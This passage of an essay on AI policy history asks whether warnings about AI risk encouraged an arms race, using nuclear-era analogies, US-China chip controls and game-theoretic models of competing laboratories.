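He therefore wanted the United States to have the advantage and to accept limits on using it, while the Pentagon wanted the advantage without those limits. Neither position depended on whether AI might kill everyone.

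The episode is still relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that a government with a comfortable lead would give up some of that lead to be more careful. When one company insisted on limits, the government found another supplier. But this was a dispute about particular military uses, and the same administration did sometimes restrain laboratories, by making Anthropic withdraw two models in June and through the voluntary White House Accord in September.

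### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race. It could provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one, because automated weapons would leave less time for decisions and neither side could count the other's AI as it counts missiles. Or it could win and then lose control of the AI it had built. The last danger is new, because missiles cannot outthink the country that built them.

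They doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true.

An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives the evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested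 $13 billion in OpenAI.

This is fairly good evidence that no Chinese Manhattan Project was under way in public, but it doesn't show that China has no interest in AGI, which the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build. A secret programme would also not appear in a published plan, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 surprised American officials who had expected it to take years longer. But anyone who wants to spend a trillion dollars on a race should have better evidence than the possibility of a secret programme, as the supposed missile gap showed.

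According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials as early as 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of public dollars so that OpenAI could compete. One of the officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

The story has already had some effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails.

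### The language of safety and the language of the bomb

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to get weaker safety standards for military AI. They call this "safety revisionism".

Their standard comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr wanted society to decide how much risk to accept and engineers only to measure it. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use.

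AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody has quantified such a claim or said what use it covers. A military buyer might hear the term and assume that a chatbot meets the same standard as an aircraft.

They are persuasive about the vocabulary, but their account of motives is weaker, because many people who fear extinction want fewer AI systems in use, including military ones. They also quote Vance's remark about hand-wringing, which looks more like contempt for safety than a misuse of it.

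Starr's limit would support the case for a pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent a year, or 10,000 expected deaths per million people each year. This is a hundred times Starr's limit, so someone who accepted both numbers would have to support a pause.

Other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. CISAC warns that the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), thinks talk of a new Manhattan Project makes the present look more orderly than it is. The government ran the original project, while AI grew out of the technology and commerce behind search engines and advertising.

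Gibbons also thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. This comparison supports restraint, and she wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of AI.

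### Chips, commerce and rivalry

The United States would have competed with China over AI even without any theory of superintelligence. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed immediately. The following year Mark Zuckerberg told senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

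AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the US–China rivalry "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. Companies also used it against people worried about AI risk. In 2024, a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

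The best evidence that people who fear AI have influenced policy is the US restrictions on chips. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer, relying on a report by WIRED, attributes the key work to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, a former extinction-risk researcher who later became RAND's president. Open Philanthropy funded the research centre where several of them had worked, and later a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. After ChatGPT appeared, Biden's advisers increasingly believed that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

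This influence was real, but it is hard to say whether it caused a build-up. The controls were meant to slow China down, much as Szilard had tried to keep nuclear research from Germany. Officials who had never heard of superintelligence could support them for ordinary military reasons. The controls probably also made the rivalry worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation lead to harsher measures on both sides.

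The Trump administration's policy is a rough test of how much the race depended on fears of superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration let Nvidia resume sales of some chips to China in 2025 and later allowed more powerful ones under certain conditions. Someone who thought the first country to build AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to sell chips to the closest competitor. Yet the government kept talking about a race, now mainly to get other countries to use American technology.

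The test is imperfect, because the companies doing most of the building still had leaders who believed in AGI, and some of those companies were founded partly out of fear of AI. But I think the risk arguments deserve a modest share of the blame for government policy. They probably made the 2022 chip controls earlier or stricter, and they gave officials the idea that the race has a finish line and the winner keeps everything. The military budgets, the resistance to regulation and the hope of selling American technology to the world all had enough support without the risk arguments.

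## How an argument for restraint can lead to a build-up: the cases compared

Officials in Washington accepted only half of the warnings about AI, but the two defence ministers in the story of the clay believed the geologist's whole warning and dug anyway. A few simple models help explain both reactions and when a warning should lead to restraint.

### The prize and the hazard

Suppose a company is deciding whether to try to build a powerful new technology. The attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success brings a prize worth V unless the technology causes a disaster, which has probability h and costs the company L. Trying is worthwhile if:

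p[(1 − h)V − hL] > c

A warning that a technology is dangerous because it is powerful raises both V and h, so it can push the decision either way. Suppose two companies each have a 10 percent chance of success. At first both expect a prize of $100 million and no danger, which makes an attempt worth $10 million. The first company goes ahead because an attempt would cost it $8 million, while the second stays out because it would have to spend $12 million.

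Both companies then read an essay arguing that the technology could transform the world or wreck it. They raise their estimate of the prize to $1 billion and expect to lose the same amount in a disaster. The first company puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent, which makes an attempt worth nothing, so it stops. The second thinks the essayist is exaggerating the danger and puts the chance at 20 percent. An attempt is now worth $60 million to it, so it starts.

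The second company would stay out only if it put the chance of disaster above 44 percent. If it expected a disaster to cost it $10 billion, 8 percent would be enough. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and the rest of the damage falls on people who have no say in the decision. A warning that convinces the public to support a ban may therefore not deter a company.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied a similar trade-off among three competing laboratories that all understand the danger. Each decides how much of its computing to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, and it considers only the part of the added risk that it bears itself. If they race, the laboratories get through the most dangerous stage in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed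 limit that maximised their joint profit, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan also varied the size of the prize, which started at half of the industry's value. When it rose to three quarters, the laboratories put as much computing as they could into research, and the risk rose to 81 percent. When it fell to a quarter, the risk fell to 49 percent. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because the starting risk of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan set up the model so that racing laboratories would use half their computing for research.

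### "It will come anyway"

In the first formula, a company that stays out avoids the disaster. A company that is sure somebody else will build the technology doesn't believe this. Let r be the rival's chance of causing a disaster, and suppose that the company, if it succeeds, replaces the rival's version with its own. Trying is then worthwhile if:

p[(1 − h)V + (r − h)L] > c

The disaster now affects the decision only through the difference between the two hazards. The first company stopped because it feared a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it decides that a rival will run the same risk anyway, an attempt is worth $50 million and it starts again. For a founder who doesn't care about the prize, V is zero, and an attempt makes sense only if r exceeds h by enough to justify the cost.

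This makes the risk of extinction a weak argument against building. Raising both hazards by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, while raising L makes entry more attractive to anyone who expects to be safer than the rival. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic followed this logic. To stop such people, a campaigner has to convince them that the rival can be stopped too, or that they are no safer than the rival.

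The formula leaves out the extra danger that a new competitor adds (d in the earlier test for founding a laboratory). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons to expect this danger. Some methods of testing and controlling AI work only while its abilities stay within a certain range, so they depend on developers holding capabilities back. A race also draws people and AI systems away from safety research.

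### Fifty careful people

Even people who care only about the common good can build too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The member who acts is likely to be the one who overestimates most, just as the winner of an auction tends to pay too much.

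If each of N people independently decides to build with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 50 people each independently have a 5 percent chance of building the technology, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, even though on average 47 or 48 of them refuse. Widespread caution in surveys of people who fear AI therefore can't show that these people's arguments produce restraint. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies the same reasoning to laboratories that might release a dangerous model, where the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everyone.

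The 92 percent figure assumes that the fifty people decide independently, but people in a small intellectual movement read the same books and talk to each other. If all fifty always reached the same decision, the chance that anyone builds would be only 5 percent. For a case in between, suppose their shared reading has a 90 percent chance of leaving each of them with a 1 percent chance of building, and a 10 percent chance of leaving each with a 41 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one person builds falls to about 46 percent. In the 41 percent case, though, about twenty of them would be expected to build.

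One decision to build can also make others more likely. Someone who would never start a race may join one because the technology now seems certain to come. Suppose there are fifty potential builders, and the first laboratory raises everyone else's chance of building from 5 to 20 percent. On average, about ten more will then build. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern better than they fit a model of fifty separate choices, since the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to existing laboratories.

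The group that matters is also limited to people with the skills and money to build frontier AI, who are only some of those who have thought about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out. The group is therefore a biased sample, and a vote within it would probably favour building.

Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. This assumption fits AI badly, and the founders of careful laboratories reject it. A founder who is much safer than the rival isn't making the mistake the model describes, but one who wrongly believes this is making a very similar mistake by overestimating r − h.

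Joseph Rotblat's career shows how much one person's judgement can matter. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt then approved a full American programme. Rotblat may therefore have done a good deal to start the Manhattan Project, although he was later the only physicist to leave it because Germany had no bomb.

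Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They could vote, follow existing rules, or demand a larger expected benefit as the group grows. American microbiologists did something like this in mid-1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI pause, but the moratorium lasted less than a year, and no company had billions of dollars at stake.

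Critics think people apply the unilateralist's curse too broadly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as affecting all agents, since those who know they are fallible can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss the awkward example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. An employee who exposes a dangerous laboratory relies on the same freedom to act alone as the founder who started it.

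The same problem can also prevent governments from adopting restraint. If an agreement requires unanimous consent, one government that misjudges the agreement's value can block it.

### Racing with and without information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much care teams would take once they were racing to build the first powerful AI. In their model:

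- Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Care therefore slows a team down.
- The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e.

The quantity e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

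| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information all increase the danger here. The race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, partly because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

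This result doesn't directly apply to warnings, because "information" in the model means knowledge of who is ahead, and every team already knows that AI can cause a disaster. But a warning could affect the other quantities. Convincing a team that a disaster would kill everyone should lower e, because a rival's success would seem less terrible by comparison, while convincing it that the winner will rule the world should raise e.

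Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's abilities, and a warning halves their enmity. The risk falls from 42 to 23 percent. If the publicity also attracts three new teams, the risk rises to 45 percent, slightly higher than before the warning.

Later work makes the result about information look less general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may compete harder when they learn that they are close. The missile gap is a discouraging example, because the United States learned that it was far ahead and still built about 1,000 Minutemen.

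In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), secrecy is the greater danger. Two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal truce more tempting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other later. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to whether monitoring would help.

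Their model also gives the best theoretical reason to think that warnings can work. The firms race when the shared danger is low, but when it is high, keeping pace with safety research replaces racing as the equilibrium, even though each firm cares only about its own profits. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced and by 10 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Both firms then do better by pacing together once racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 10 percent a year. That is a horrifying risk for everyone else, but a warning that convinced both firms of it could end the race.

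In Gan's model, all laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would learn of the discoveries too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain this. A warning that a rival is ahead could therefore encourage carelessness even in people who know the danger, though no laboratory game has stakes like those of a real AI race.

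### Drawing attention to a danger

Landau-Taylor's "arms race" objection was familiar in the movement by 2013. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already named one version of the problem, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a particularly powerful idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. An enemy has countless ways to do harm and doesn't know which would work best, so defenders who publicly discuss their greatest weakness save him from having to search for it.

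The idea of a superhuman machine was no secret, since the mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Yudkowsky and others could still make an attempt more likely by getting more people to consider building one. In the formula for the unilateralist's curse, publicity raises N, the number of people who consider acting. If ten people have considered building a dangerous machine and each has a 10 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 65 percent. Suppose a frightening book brings the number to 100 and cuts each person's chance to 3 percent. Each person is then much less likely to try, but the chance of at least one attempt rises to 95 percent.

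Respectability can have a similar effect. Bostrom observed that serious academics avoid subjects popular with crackpots to protect their reputations. AGI was such a subject when DeepMind was looking for money. Once AGI became respectable, it was easier to recruit people both to research its safety and to build it.

Bostrom acknowledged that studying existential risks might do more harm than good, but wrote that "one likes to believe" it tends to reduce them. His book *Superintelligence* later helped motivate OpenAI's founders.

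Staying silent is also risky. Attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it. In the 1980s, the British government's effort to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, helped make it a bestseller. Without public warnings about AI, companies might have reached powerful AI somewhat later, but with far fewer people working on safety. An attention hazard is a reason to ask who is likely to hear a warning and what they can do about it, but it doesn't settle whether to give one.

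Bostrom also argued that if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new ones faster may not increase its lead and may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. MIRVs are a good example.

### The seven cases side by side

The 1939 letter and the missile gap form one case, but they have separate rows here because different people made the arguments and asked for different things.

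| Case | What people recommended | Who used the argument | What followed | Evidence that the argument caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter | Faster uranium research | Roosevelt's government | The Manhattan Project | Moderate for an earlier start, weak for the whole project |
| Missile gap | Forces able to survive an attack | The Air Force, senators and Kennedy | About 1,000 Minutemen | Moderate for the way officials judged the threat, weak for the number of missiles |
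| Assured destruction and the ABM Treaty | A ceiling on forces and no large missile defences | McNamara, later arms negotiators | Limits on launchers and defences, but more warheads | Moderate for the last cut in Minutemen, weak for the treaty |
| Campaigns to pause or stop AI | A pause or ban | Campaigners and some members of Congress | Bills and public support, but no halt | Weak in both directions |
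| DeepMind and OpenAI | Early on, building safe AI before others built it carelessly | Founders and early investors | Two frontier laboratories | Strong that OpenAI owes its existence to it, moderate for DeepMind, weak for how much sooner AI arrived |
| Anthropic | Building frontier models in order to make them safe | Its founders and staff | Another frontier laboratory, and safety policies that rivals partly copied | Strong for the founding, weak for the net effect on risk |
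| GPT-2 and Claude Mythos | Delayed or limited release | The developers, and reporters covering them | Short delays and a lot of publicity | Strong for the delays, weak for any effect on investment |
| *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* | An American lead, or deterrence by sabotage | Officials and companies that wanted an American lead | More talk of a race with China | Weak for these texts, moderate for earlier chip controls by people with similar fears |

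The best evidence that fear of AI led to more AI development comes from the founding of the leading laboratories. The evidence that the public campaigns of 2023 and later also sped up development is weak. By then, these laboratories already existed, and investors already knew that AI might be valuable.

So the counter-charge is much stronger against the arguments of 2010 to 2021 than against later demands for a halt. The first formula helps explain why. A warning can raise the perceived prize, V, the most when hardly anyone believes the technology is possible. After ChatGPT, most investors already thought V was enormous, so a warning could add relatively little to it.

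### Who paid, and what they asked for

The Air Force paid for most of RAND's early work and also bought the bombers and missiles that RAND studied. The foundations and donors who paid for early work on AI risk weren't customers for AI, so there is somewhat less reason to suspect that its writers simply supplied arguments their funders wanted.

That protection has weakened as the movement and the laboratories have grown closer. Landau-Taylor points out that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Anthropic also received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then effective altruism's second-largest donor. Many people who now study AI risk work at the laboratories, and some own shares in them. RAND was a nonprofit, so its analysts had no shares in it that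 could gain value from Air Force missile orders.

The cases also differ in what people asked for. Officials could adopt the proposals of Szilard, Wohlstetter and Aschenbrenner more or less as written. Someone who reads a call for a pause and decides to build AI has to reject its conclusion first, and many readers won't. I think this difference helps defend AI risk reasoning, though the unilateralist's curse limits how much, because one rich reader who rejects the conclusion may be enough to start a build-up.

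### Who could refuse, and who could act alone

Dissenters can speak publicly much more easily in AI than they could in wartime physics. Officials could silence Rotblat when he left the Manhattan Project, while Jacob Coxon could explain his resignation from Anthropic to a very large audience.

But AI researchers can also leave and start a competitor, an option Rotblat lacked. The Manhattan Project lost one physicist when he resigned. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers when Dario Amodei and his colleagues left, but they then started another frontier laboratory. Researchers who refuse to work on AI are more likely to slow it if they refuse together, as the microbiologists did in 1974.

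The number of independent buyers also differs. Only the federal government could order Minuteman missiles for the United States, so when McNamara stopped at 1,000, no company could decide to build more. In AI, a careful company can stop while its competitors continue. Gan estimated that if one of three laboratories cut its research to the very low level that the common rule would require, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

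For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord, which calls for safety controls and audits but lets each company choose its own speed. Even if all three laboratories raised the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, partly because they would respond by racing faster.

Private companies are easier to restrain than rival superpowers because a government can give them orders, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But nobody has that power over both American and Chinese AI, just as nobody had it over both the American and Soviet missile forces.
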